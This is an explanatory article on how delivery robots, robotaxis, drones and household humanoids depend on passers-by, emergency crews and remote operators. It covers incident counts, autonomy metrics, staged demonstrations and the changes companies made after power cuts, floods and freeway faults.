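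The company also points out that 25% of its regular British customers are disabled or live with someone who is. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about a quarter of people in the United Kingdom are disabled, even before counting those who live with them. Delivery robots may still be very useful to some disabled customers. They may also help blind pedestrians. Coco, another delivery robot company, has begun to share the pavement hazards its robots detect with a navigation app for blind people (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*).

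In April 2026 a British member of parliament asked what the government had done to assess the robots' effect on wheelchair users and people with impaired vision. The minister promised public consultation and an impact assessment for any new regulations (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The sight-loss charity RNIB raises a similar concern about robotaxis, noting that pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't choose whether to share the street with them.

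### Two counts from Chicago

In Chicago, the problem looks much larger in residents' reports than in the companies' own. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents there in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. But residents had submitted more than 350 incident reports by 8 December through the website of a petition to pause the robots, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

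If each resident's report described a separate incident during those miles, there was one incident about every 86 miles. The companies' five reports over the same distance would give one every 6,000 miles. Neither rate is reliable. The petition's organisers wanted the city to pause the programme, and several people may have reported the same robot. The companies have little reason to report minor trouble. The city's permit requires them to report injuries, according to CBS News, so a robot that forces someone into the road without hurting them may appear only in the residents' count.

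Accounts of an injury can differ. A 33-year-old man said he needed stitches and a tetanus injection after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

In August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in Chicago changed route at the same time, and a runner filmed them crowding the pavement. The company blamed a deployment error and apologised (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

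### Who closes a robotaxi's door?

Robotaxi passengers do small jobs that a taxi driver would otherwise do, such as checking that they have shut the door. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't safely drive away. Waymo's Jaguars have no motor to close their doors, so a person has to do it. The next passenger or somebody walking past can often do this.

When nobody helps a stuck car, Waymo pays someone to do it. In early 2026 the delivery company DoorDash offered a driver in Atlanta $6.25 to travel to a Waymo car less than a mile away and close its door, plus $5 once the door was closed. Tow truck drivers in Los Angeles have taken similar jobs through an app called Honk for about $20.

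These payments are for help that bystanders usually give for free. Pushing a door takes a few seconds, so most of the money pays for getting a person to the car. Passers-by are valuable to the company because they are already there. Robotaxis with powered doors, such as Zoox's, should rarely need this help unless something jams the door.

### Emergency crews and blocked vehicles

Police officers and firefighters may have to direct a robotaxi by hand, find another route around it or drive it away themselves. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to have them removed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). He said Waymo had responded well once the city reported the problems, but he wanted a direct line to the company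 and wanted it to act before officials had to call.

Tow truck operators told Axios that they had spent hours removing Waymo cars. Towing was probably a small part of the disruption, because Waymo's own figures show that crews had to fetch a car after fewer than 4% of the stops. But a car that stops for half an hour before driving on can still hold up an ambulance, so the number of towed cars is a poor measure of the effect on emergency crews.

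In March 2026, while emergency crews were responding to a mass shooting in central Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and moved it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that new state rules, including a requirement for emergency response plans, followed several cases of robotaxis blocking first responders.

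Delivery robots can also block emergency crews. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a Los Angeles fire engine that was responding to a call, Disability Scoop reported.

It is hard to tell from such cases whether the problem is growing. San Francisco's fire department counted 55 incidents of driverless cars interfering with its work in roughly the first seven months of 2023, when Cruise was still operating there. Comparing that figure with a count from 2026 would require accounting for the larger fleet and the different company.

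### How a responder takes over

If the car has a steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo's Jaguars do, an officer can drive it out of the way. The officer contacts the company through its hotline or the car's intercom. Staff check who is asking, make sure the car is stationary, unlock it and switch off automated driving so the car won't start moving while someone is climbing in. The officer can then sit in the driver's seat and drive normally.

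Taking over a stuck car can be quick if someone at the company answers, but during the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers were on hold for most of the time they spent on Waymo's hotline. A crew that needs the company's staff to release the controls depends on the same people who are already struggling to answer requests from the cars. Taking over also occupies an officer who may have more urgent work at the scene.

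Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so nobody at the scene can drive it normally. Zoox told Senator Markey that its remote staff can't drive it either and only give guidance. They can suggest a path out of the way if the car's software is working. Otherwise, emergency crews must wait for Zoox staff to arrive or have the car towed. Pushing it by hand may not work, because an electric car doesn't roll freely with its parking brake on.

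Emergency crews already deal with parked cars whose owners can't be found, but those cars are mostly at the kerb, while a robotaxi may stop in the middle of the road. Cars without steering wheels are also likely to become more common. Zoox won federal approval for paid rides in July 2026, and Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 Zoox cars a year, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

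### Who should bear the work?

Critics say that robot companies are passing part of their operating costs to the public. One person in Dobrosovestnova's collection of posts called helping the robots "Crowd-sourced free labor". Dobrosovestnova thinks this is partly right, because freeing a stuck robot helps its owner earn money. But she also sees the help as care, for the robot or for the neighbour waiting for a meal, and argues that neither description is complete.

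The criticism is most persuasive when people have no choice about dealing with the robot. A passer-by can choose whether to free a robot from the snow, but a wheelchair user can't get past one blocking a narrow pavement, and an ambulance crew can't ignore a car blocking its route. Taxpayers also pay for the crew's time, even if they never use a robotaxi.

Companies cover some of these costs. Waymo pays to have its cars' doors closed and its cars towed, and Chicago made Coco and Serve responsible for repairing two bus shelters that their robots shattered in March 2026. Waymo has also trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Training should make each encounter shorter, but the public pays for the time officers spend in training unless Waymo does.

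The companies' best argument is that robotaxis may save emergency crews more work than they create, by preventing crashes that police and paramedics would have to attend. Waymo estimates that over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The argument is harder to apply to delivery robots, because the couriers they replace might have come on foot or by bicycle.

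The burden that stuck robots place on emergency crews depends on when they get stuck as well as how often. Suppose one Waymo trip in 10,000 took up ten minutes of a police officer's time. At 400,000 trips a week, that would total less than seven hours across all of Waymo's cities, which is a light burden. It would be much more serious if most of those hours fell on a single evening when a city had no power. Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill could show how long crews take to clear a group of stopped cars before they have to do it in a real emergency.

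To measure the burden, cities would need to record when staff start and finish dealing with each incident involving a robot, and companies would need to publish the miles their robots travel. Most robotaxi companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained in ABC News' report. The logs would also need to include delivery vans and private cars that block emergency vehicles, for cities to tell whether robotaxis are worse than the traffic they replace.

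Companies that operate pavement robots already have much of the evidence. The robots' cameras and motion sensors could show how often a stuck robot moved only after someone pushed it, and how often pedestrians changed course to avoid one. An independent researcher would have to check a sample of the recordings, because small actions such as lifting a bag are easy to miss. Even complete recordings would leave out disabled people who now avoid certain streets because of the robots, so a survey would be needed to find them.

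## How do delivery, warehouse and household robots use remote workers?

Waymo's remote agents mostly answer questions while the car drives itself. For other robots, a remote worker may drive a delivery robot across a junction, order a drone to land, click on the parcel a robotic arm should lift, or control a humanoid robot's hands while it does a whole load of laundry.

Speed explains part of the difference. A pavement robot at 5 km/h travels about 40 cm during a 300 ms delay, so a person can steer it over a connection that would be dangerous for a car in traffic. The rest depends mostly on how much harm a stop or an error can do and how much the robot's surroundings vary.

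| Robot | Cost of a stop | Cost of an error | Setting | Remote person's usual job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement delivery robot | Low on a wide pavement, high on a crossing | A collision at low speed | Varied, but the same streets every day | Help at crossings and obstacles |
| Delivery drone | High, because it must stay airborne or land | A falling aircraft | Mostly open air | Oversee many flights |
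| Warehouse picking arm | A few seconds of lost work | Usually a dropped item | One workstation, thousands of products | Choose what to grasp and where |
| Household humanoid | Low for most chores | Breakage or injury | Every home is different | Control the whole body |

### Serve, Coco and Starship

Serve Robotics' remote supervisors both watch robots and respond when robots call for help. The company had over 2,000 robots at the end of 2025. Its annual report for that year, *Form 10-K*, says remote staff monitor the robots by video and can assist at crossings or when a robot can't find a way through. According to *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), a stuck robot flags the problem and a supervisor gives it "corrective guidance". If a robot detects an impact, a supervisor reviews the event and may pass it to an incident team, which decides whether somebody should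 fetch the robot.

Coco chose to have people pilot its delivery robots remotely from the start and to use the growing fleet to train its autopilot. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that other companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without deploying many robots. In April 2025, Coco's pilots were still taking control at busy junctions and construction zones, according to *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025).

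In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its new model, Coco 2, as a shift from human guidance to "full autonomy". *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reported that the robot can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph. At that speed it travels 1.7 m during a 300 ms delay, which gives Coco a practical reason to want less remote driving. Human workers still help to track congested areas, according to Jones.

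Starship's delivery robots normally drive themselves, and remote operators can step in when a situation is ambiguous. In April 2026 the company had more than 3,000 robots making over 125,000 road crossings a day, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026). Two months later the company announced that it would wind down deliveries on American university campuses and concentrate on groceries and hot food in cities (Starship Technologies, 2026). That could make navigation harder for the robots, because city pavements tend to be less uniform than campus paths.

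### What "99% autonomous" measures

These companies define autonomy differently. When Serve Robotics claimed Level 4 in 2022, it meant that its robots could "operate routinely without human intervention". The claim covered some deliveries in certain areas, according to Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist*. Serve argued that a company relying on remote operators for safety needs a perfectly reliable mobile network. This is a good reason for robots to brake by themselves, but it doesn't rule out remote help with crossing roads, which Serve's supervisors still provide.

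Coco defines full autonomy mainly by contrast with its earlier remote-driven robots. Starship says its robots are "99%+ autonomous", and the company profile *Starship Technologies* repeats the figure without defining it. The remaining 1% could refer to distance, time, deliveries or decisions. If people helped at 1% of road crossings, Starship's staff would handle about 1,250 crossings a day. If they helped with 1% of deliveries, the number of interventions could be much smaller, because one delivery may include several crossings.

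Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, has robots in Seoul's Gangnam district that cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, according to Lee (2026). The headline, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, wrongly applies the figure to journeys. Robots could cover 99.2% of their distance unaided and still need brief help on every trip.

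*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) overstates the role of remote staff. According to its headline, they steer the robot through every crosswalk, but Woowa's figures don't show that.

Measuring autonomy by distance also leaves out the time robots spend standing still. Woowa's robots drive more than 7,000 km a month by themselves, and people are involved in roughly another 56 km. A robot that waits ten minutes for an operator to find a way round scaffolding adds nothing to that 56 km. With 20 robots on the street 14 hours a day, the fleet's average speed is below 1 km/h, so the robots must be stationary for most of their shift. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for orders and customers, but the 99.2% figure doesn't measure how much is spent waiting for help.

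### Has the human work fallen?

Woowa offers the best evidence that delivery robots now need less remote help. Its remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their level when the service started in February 2025, and one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots instead of two or three. This leaves an operator at most three minutes for each hour a robot works, down from 20 to 30.

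Part of that gain comes from reorganising the work. Operators used to watch every robot, but the monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. The robots also update their maps as they work, so one robot's encounter with a construction site can help the next robot. Woowa reported these numbers itself, and they come from one district with a delivery radius of about 2.5 km, where the robots pass the same kerbs every day.

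The robots probably need more human help in total than they did at launch. Monthly distance driven has risen about 125-fold since then, while the average trip became only 17% longer between March 2025 and October 2026. If deliveries rose about a hundredfold and each now needs an eighth as many interventions, people intervene roughly 13 times as often as in the first month.

Serve's figures are harder to interpret. Rojas reports that new navigation software cut supervisor interventions by a third in its early rollout and made robots more than 50% faster in crowded places. If the cut is per mile, a robot in those places would need two-thirds as much help per mile but cover one and a half times as many miles per hour, so it would call a supervisor just as often per hour. Each delivery would need less human work, but a supervisor could not look after more robots. If the cut is per hour, the improvement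 is larger. Serve has not published the underlying rate, as BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out, so outsiders cannot check how many interventions the cut removed.

The size of the team also depends on how quickly help has to arrive. In Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, Coco's executives discuss having one person watch ten robots. They say the arrangement is "not usable" if one robot stalls and the other orders each arrive five minutes late. Spare staff are worth paying for when robots deliver hot food, because the robots can't wait long in a queue for help.

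### One pilot, many drones

A drone can't pull over to wait for instructions, because hovering uses up its battery and a fixed-wing drone has to keep circling. Drone companies therefore let software handle the moment-to-moment flying and give the remote pilot a few high-level commands.

Before take-off, a delivery drone's software plans a route and checks it against the weather, the battery and other traffic. A remote pilot then watches a map of all the flights and responds to alerts. In highly automated services, the pilot can stop further launches or tell a drone to hold, return or land, but doesn't steer it with a joystick. If the radio link fails, the drone follows a plan stored on board, such as returning to base.

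Problems that affect the whole fleet matter more for drones than for pavement robots. If a storm approaches while one pilot has 32 drones in the air, recalling them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take more than five minutes. The pilot needs a single command that recalls them all, and the software has to plan routes back that avoid collisions.

Part 107, the standard US rule for small drones, allows a pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can permit more for a particular company. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, has reportedly won approval for up to 32 drones per pilot. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would make it routine for one person to oversee several drones flying out of sight.

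The limit of 32 aircraft applies to a particular system and doesn't show how many aircraft a pilot usually oversees or how often they intervene.

### Choosing a grasp point in a warehouse

A picking arm takes items out of a bin and puts them in a box or on a conveyor. It stays in one place under constant light, but the items vary enormously, and a shiny bag on top of another shiny bag can look like one object. Some suppliers, such as Plus One Robotics in Texas, connect the arm to a remote worker for these cases. The exchange typically goes as follows:

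1. A camera above the bin records a colour picture and the distance to each point in it.
2. Software marks out the separate items and scores places where the gripper or suction cup might hold them.
3. If no score is high enough, the system sends the picture to a remote worker.
4. The worker clicks on a suitable spot or draws a line round one item.
5. The software uses the distance data to turn the click into a position in space, then plans a movement that avoids the sides of the bin.
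6. The arm tries to lift the item. A pressure or weight sensor detects whether it has succeeded.
7. The system stores the picture, the click and the result as a training example.

The remote worker never moves the arm, so a delay of a second hardly matters. A wrong answer usually causes only one failed lift, which the sensor detects at once, and the worker can then try another spot. By contrast, the Waymo car in Austin had no safe way to test the remote agent's answer of "No" about the school bus.

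Short answers also let one person help many arms. If an arm makes 600 picks an hour and needs help with 2% of them, at five seconds each, it uses one minute of human time an hour. Sixty such arms would fully occupy one worker, and a team would need fewer arms per worker to avoid queues. Plus One has advertised that one worker can help as many as 50 robots, which is plausible on those assumptions, but not if the warehouse switches to products that the software has never handled.

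### NEO and its remote experts

1X, a robotics company founded in Norway, sells a humanoid called NEO for household chores. It opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, buyers get "basic autonomy" that will improve over time and a "Scheduled Expert Mode" for complex tasks the robot doesn't know, such as laundry.

The page says the expert can "remotely supervise" NEO, but the work may be much closer to doing the chore by hand. The Robot Report calls the experts teleoperators. An operator typically wears a virtual reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the operator's hand movements. When 1X opened orders, its staff in the United States were expected to perform most tasks this way, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried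 the robot did not see it do anything autonomously.

Folding laundry remotely occupies an operator for the whole chore, so each robot doing it needs its own operator. Appointments let 1X spread out the demand for operators, but they don't help when a robot drops a jar during an unsupervised job.

A remote worker who sees into a living room can also learn far more about the owner than one who sees a junction. 1X says an operator needs the owner's approval, sees blurred images of people and must respect areas the owner has marked off limits, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. People who order early must also let 1X collect training data in their homes. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), buyers declare that they have read the privacy policy and consent to it.

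These protections have limits. Blurring a face doesn't hide a letter on the table, and a robot that stays out of a bedroom may still see in through the open door. The buyer's consent is also a poor substitute for that of a guest or cleaner, who has accepted no terms and may not know that a person is operating the robot.

By late 2026 these robots were still at an early stage. 1X planned to deliver NEO by December but had not said which functions would work without a person, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. Sales figures for humanoids can exaggerate how much they are used. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Customers had bought most of the others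 for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

### How a recorded chore becomes training data

When an operator uses NEO to fold a towel, the robot can record its camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands at each moment. Engineers cut the recording into tasks, label each one with an instruction such as "fold the towel", and remove or mark the failures.

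Developers then train a neural network to reproduce the operator's commands, a method called imitation learning. In the simplest form, the network f takes the robot's observation o at one moment, including the instruction, and outputs a command f(o). Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of |f(o) − a|² over all the recordings, where a is the operator's command. Many newer systems predict a short sequence of movements instead of one, which makes the motion smoother.

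The main weakness of a network trained on operators' recordings is that errors accumulate over a long chore. A robot with a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each of 500 steps will finish about 61% of the time. Smaller errors can also compound. If a towel slips slightly to the left, it may end up in a position no operator recorded, where the network's next command is likely to be worse.

When a person takes over just after a robot loses the corner of a towel, the recording can be used to show the robot how to recover from a mistake it actually makes. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* describes this use of interventions as common across the humanoid industry. Yuan and colleagues' system, which asks a person to take over an arm when none of the system's own movements will work, produces the same sort of recording.

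More data doesn't necessarily make a robot more independent. A robot trained on a thousand recordings of one operator folding square towels in one kitchen may learn little about folding fitted sheets. It will also copy the operator's habits and mistakes unless engineers remove them from the data.

### Demonstrations with a person behind them

A video of a robot at work may not make clear who is controlling it. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a clip of the company's Optimus humanoid folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then wrote that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

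In October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles while remote staff helped to control them. The robots' own software reportedly handled some of the walking, and at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. But people who saw only the broadcast could easily have thought that software was handling the conversation and bartending too.

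In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's hands screwing in a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in Wired, reports that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely during filming. The demonstration is still good evidence about the hardware, because a clumsy hand could not pick a grape under anyone's control. It is much weaker evidence about whether the software could choose and complete those movements in a customer's kitchen.

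Some humanoid demonstrations have no hidden operator. 钟 contrasts NEO's video with one from earlier in 2026 in which a robot from Figure, a rival company, washed dishes under the control of its own AI model. To compare such videos fairly, a viewer needs to know who or what chose each movement, how many attempts failed and whether the robot had practised in that room.

### A stage or a permanent service?

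The makers see remote work as a way to provide a useful service now while collecting data from every intervention to make future ones less likely. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa's robotics laboratory, told Lee that his team had gradually transferred decisions from people to the system. Interventions per delivery have fallen, which supports his account.

Sceptics see delivery robots as a labour service sold as a machine. BTW Media argues that Serve's savings shrink if its robots often need help at junctions, on crowded pavements or where the network is bad. Rojas compares the staffing behind a large fleet to a "distributed call center". Gray and Suri describe a paradox in which each advance in automation creates new tasks for people. Woowa, for example, is exploring deliveries by lift to individual doorsteps, which will create new situations where its robots need help just as they become proficient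 on the street.

Both sides can be right about the same company, since human time per delivery can fall while the number of remote workers rises. Human time per delivery matters more to the customer, because a robot that needs three minutes of a person's time per hour works mostly on its own, however many people support the fleet.

The makers' case is weaker for household robots. Pavement robots repeat their routes and picking arms repeat one action, but NEO has to work in homes with different rooms, belongings and standards of tidiness. 1X also can't afford to provide much human help permanently at its current price. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly fee pays for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, and leaves nothing for the robot. 1X must therefore reduce the human work, raise the price, limit the hours or accept a loss.

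A useful test of how much robots depend on remote operators would use the same task each time. For example, 1X could publish every six months how many minutes of an operator's time it takes to fold a standard load of laundry in homes where its NEO robot has never worked. A company that measured only the share of all tasks its robots completed alone could improve its score by giving them more easy tasks, such as switching off lights.

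## What have designers changed?

Robotaxi companies have tried to make their cars need less help, stop in better places when help doesn't arrive, and avoid conditions they handle badly. They have also tried to make remote support more dependable. Later storms, traffic jams and roadworks tested some of these changes, but for others the only evidence is the companies' own accounts.

| Change | Later event that tested it | What happened |
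|---|---|---|
| Giving Waymo's cars information about power cuts | None known | – |
| Training software on remote agents' answers | None known | – |
| Pulling over when help fails | Traffic jam, 4 July 2026 | Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck; the cause is unclear |
| Reducing service before storms | Flooding, 18 November 2026 | Some cars got stuck before Waymo paused the service |
| Repairing Waymo's freeway software | Roadworks, October and November 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again |
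| Moving work between support centres | None known | – |

### Telling cars about a power cut

In January 2026 Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission about two changes it had made since the San Francisco power cut. Staff now get an alert when cars suddenly send more requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and means they send fewer requests.

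The marking changes how a car should interpret the same camera image. Suppose that one traffic light in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and that a certain image is 1,000 times more likely if the light is dark than if it is lit but hard to see. Given that image, the chance that the light is dark is only about 9%, so the car has good reason to ask. In a blacked-out region where half the lights are dark, the chance given the same image is 99.9%.

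Marking a region as blacked out replaces hundreds of questions with one decision. The marking has to stay accurate as the utility restores power street by street. If a street is still marked after its traffic lights come back on, a car that can't see a red light clearly may treat it as dead, stop briefly and then cross on red. The marking also doesn't help a car find a gap among drivers who refuse to take turns.

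The alert may come too late to be much use. The outage became significant at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025). But Waymo's requests did not surge until about 5 p.m., less than an hour before it suspended service. An alert based on the number of dark traffic lights, or on the utility's outage data, could have given Waymo's staff several hours' warning.

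Waymo did not tell the commission how many requests the marking prevents. It could estimate the number by replaying that evening's logs in a simulator with the region marked.

### Learning from remote agents' answers

Engineers can use remote agents' answers to retrain the software so that it needs less help later. They store each answer with the car's sensor data, scene description and plan. Reviewers remove wrong answers, and engineers train the software until it makes the agent's choice by itself. Before releasing the new version, they replay older scenes to check that it hasn't become worse at anything else.

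Motional's cars suit this method because they send the agent a plan to approve or replace. Suppose the planning software scores every possible path and picks the highest. When an agent replaces the car's path, engineers can adjust the software to reduce

ln(1 + e^(s_car − s_agent))

where s_car and s_agent are the scores of the two paths. If the software scored its own path 2 and the agent's path 1, this comes to 1.31. If retraining changes the scores to 1 and 3, it falls to 0.13, and the software now picks the agent's path. This is a common formula for learning from comparisons, but Motional did not tell Senator Markey which method it uses.

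Waymo's agents often supply facts, which could be used as labels to train perception software. Training on a wrong answer would do lasting harm. If Waymo had added the agent's "No" about the Austin school bus to its training data without checking it, the software would have been trained on a bus with active signals labelled as having them off. When the software makes an error with high confidence, the car doesn't request help, so agents provide no correction.

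There is little published evidence of how well training on corrections works on the road. Motional's cars and Woowa's delivery robots seem to need less help than they did, but other changes could explain much of the improvement. To isolate the effect of corrections, a company could train one version of its software with them and one without, then compare how often each sends a help request on the same streets.

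### Where a car stops

A stopped robotaxi is much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 m to stop from 25 mph, but about 104 m from 65 mph. If a van ahead swerves and reveals a stationary robotaxi 60 m away, only the driver going 25 mph can stop in time. In Wuhan, drivers ran into the back of several stopped Baidu robotaxis.

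A car stopped near an emergency can block an ambulance or the route for a fire hose. A car whose only response to trouble is to stop also can't obey California's orders to leave an emergency area.

In the file that begins with Interiano's letter, the companies gave Markey different accounts of what their cars do without a connection. Waymo and Zoox wrote that their cars can still pull over by themselves. Motional's cars may move to a safe position or stay where they are, depending on the road. Nuro promised that its vehicles would come to "a safe state" but did not specify where.

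A car can only pull over if there is space at the side of the road. On 4 July 2026, crowds left San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show while the Golden Gate Bridge was closed. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

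Many people nearby lost phone service that night. Koopman told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. These problems may explain some of the delays, but the station did not establish that the cars had lost their connection. Heavy traffic could have trapped them anyway, as it trapped other drivers.

Waymo could deal with the empty batteries more simply, by keeping cars with little charge away from large events or calling them back before the crowd leaves. Backup communications might help too. After the December power cut, Smith wrote that he had not asked Waymo whether its cars could use several mobile networks or some alternative to them. A second network would help if one failed, but perhaps not if a crowd overloaded both.

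### Cars that block one another

Smith thought the December jams might be hard to clear if Waymo's system treated each car as independent. A system for the whole fleet could record which car blocks which and show agents the front car's request first. If three cars form a loop, each waiting for the next, there is no front car, and one has to reverse. ABC7 San Francisco had previously reported that three Waymo cars in a "standoff" caused a traffic jam.

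He also said the cars might have rejected everything their agents could suggest. A strict safety check on paths protects people, but at a crowded junction it may rule out every path. Coordination could also help here, by moving a different car to open a path that passes the check.

Waymo did some simple coordination during the power cut by directing its cars to park so it could return them to depots in waves. But its January filing did not mention any system for working out which cars block others. In July, a passenger told ABC7 San Francisco that she had seen "just a row of Waymos" and no ordinary cars. A row of cars in a traffic jam doesn't prove that they were blocking one another, but Waymo has given no sign that it has closed the gap Smith described.

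### Driving in fewer places and conditions

While engineers repair a fault, a company can keep its cars away from the conditions that trigger it. Waymo set such limits after one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026, but they did not prevent disruption in the storm of 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., after several cars had caused traffic jams.

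Waymo acted sooner when the next storm approached, stopping its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November with no end date, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) described a pause across the whole Bay Area during Thanksgiving week.

An early pause is effective at keeping cars out of floods, but it stops all service, including trips on streets that stay dry. Waymo told the California commission in January that it provided tens of thousands of paid trips a day in the state. The Bay Area is one of its main markets there, so a pause of several days probably cancels tens of thousands of trips. It also leaves riders without a robotaxi in weather when few want to walk.

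A repair that Waymo made in June failed on freeways. When California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways in November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that three of them had entered a work zone near Burlingame "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

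Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entry to 5 November, but Rivers, describing the recall filing, reports that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. If these are the same event and the later date is correct, Waymo's update of 6 November also failed. On either date, every car had had the June repair for more than four months.

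Waymo has since stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Avoiding freeways makes long trips much slower. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 60 mph but 29 minutes at an average of 25 mph, so each car can carry fewer passengers in a day.

A company could handle faults around school buses similarly, by keeping its cars off certain streets when pupils travel. Those hours are predictable, which makes such a limit easier to plan than one for floods. But buses pick up pupils all along their routes, so a limit covering only the streets beside schools would miss many stops.

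### Making remote support more dependable

Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, which should reduce mistakes, although it did not prevent the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. It also means that in a power cut, when hundreds of cars send the same type of request, only agents certified for that type can reply. Waymo has not said how many agents hold each certificate.

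Waymo's four support centres can take over one another's work. Zoox also has several centres, and Motional has one. A second site protects against a local failure only if its staff have time to spare. Suppose four equal centres are busy 60% of the time and one closes. The other three are then busy 80% of the time, which is manageable. If all four had been 80% busy, the remaining three would have more work than they could do. Waymo's Event Response Team works only in the United States, so centres in the Philippines can't fully replace the American ones.

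Much of the industry's common guidance comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of vehicle and technology companies under SAE. Its best practice on remote assistance (AVSC, 2023) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and makes suggestions for training. It divides remote assistance into collecting data from the vehicle, recognising a trigger for help, and responding.

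AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes an example from the best practice in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may follow the markings, then drives round the blockage by itself.

The guidance treats remote assistance as not critical to safety, because the vehicle must stay safe without it. Koopman called the document useful and told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a cost problem but not a safety problem. He saw the danger in a car that should have called for help but was "driving confused without realizing it". The December power cut revealed another danger, which is that a car waiting in a junction for an answer can delay an ambulance, even if the car itself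 is safe.

TÜV SÜD used this best practice, an industry guide, to audit Waymo's remote assistance programme, as Waymo (2025) announced. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the auditors examined training, working practices, cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. In a separate audit, they checked how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough for public roads.

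Waymo was a core member of the consortium in 2023 (AutoVision News), and all members must agree before the consortium publishes a best practice (SAE Update, 2024). Waymo could therefore have blocked any part of the standard that its auditors later applied. Members are unlikely to all agree to a rule that requires much more than the least willing of them already does. Their guidance may still be good, because companies that run remote assistance know the work well.

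Waymo's summary of the audit includes no error rate for its agents and no test of how quickly they reply when demand surges. The power cut came about a month after the announcement, and the wrong answer in Austin followed in January. Neither event contradicts the auditors' findings, because staff can follow every procedure and still reply late or make a mistake. In August 2026, too late for the audit to use, AVSC (2026) published a best practice on the training, assessment and human factors of remote assistance, which is more relevant to the Austin mistake.

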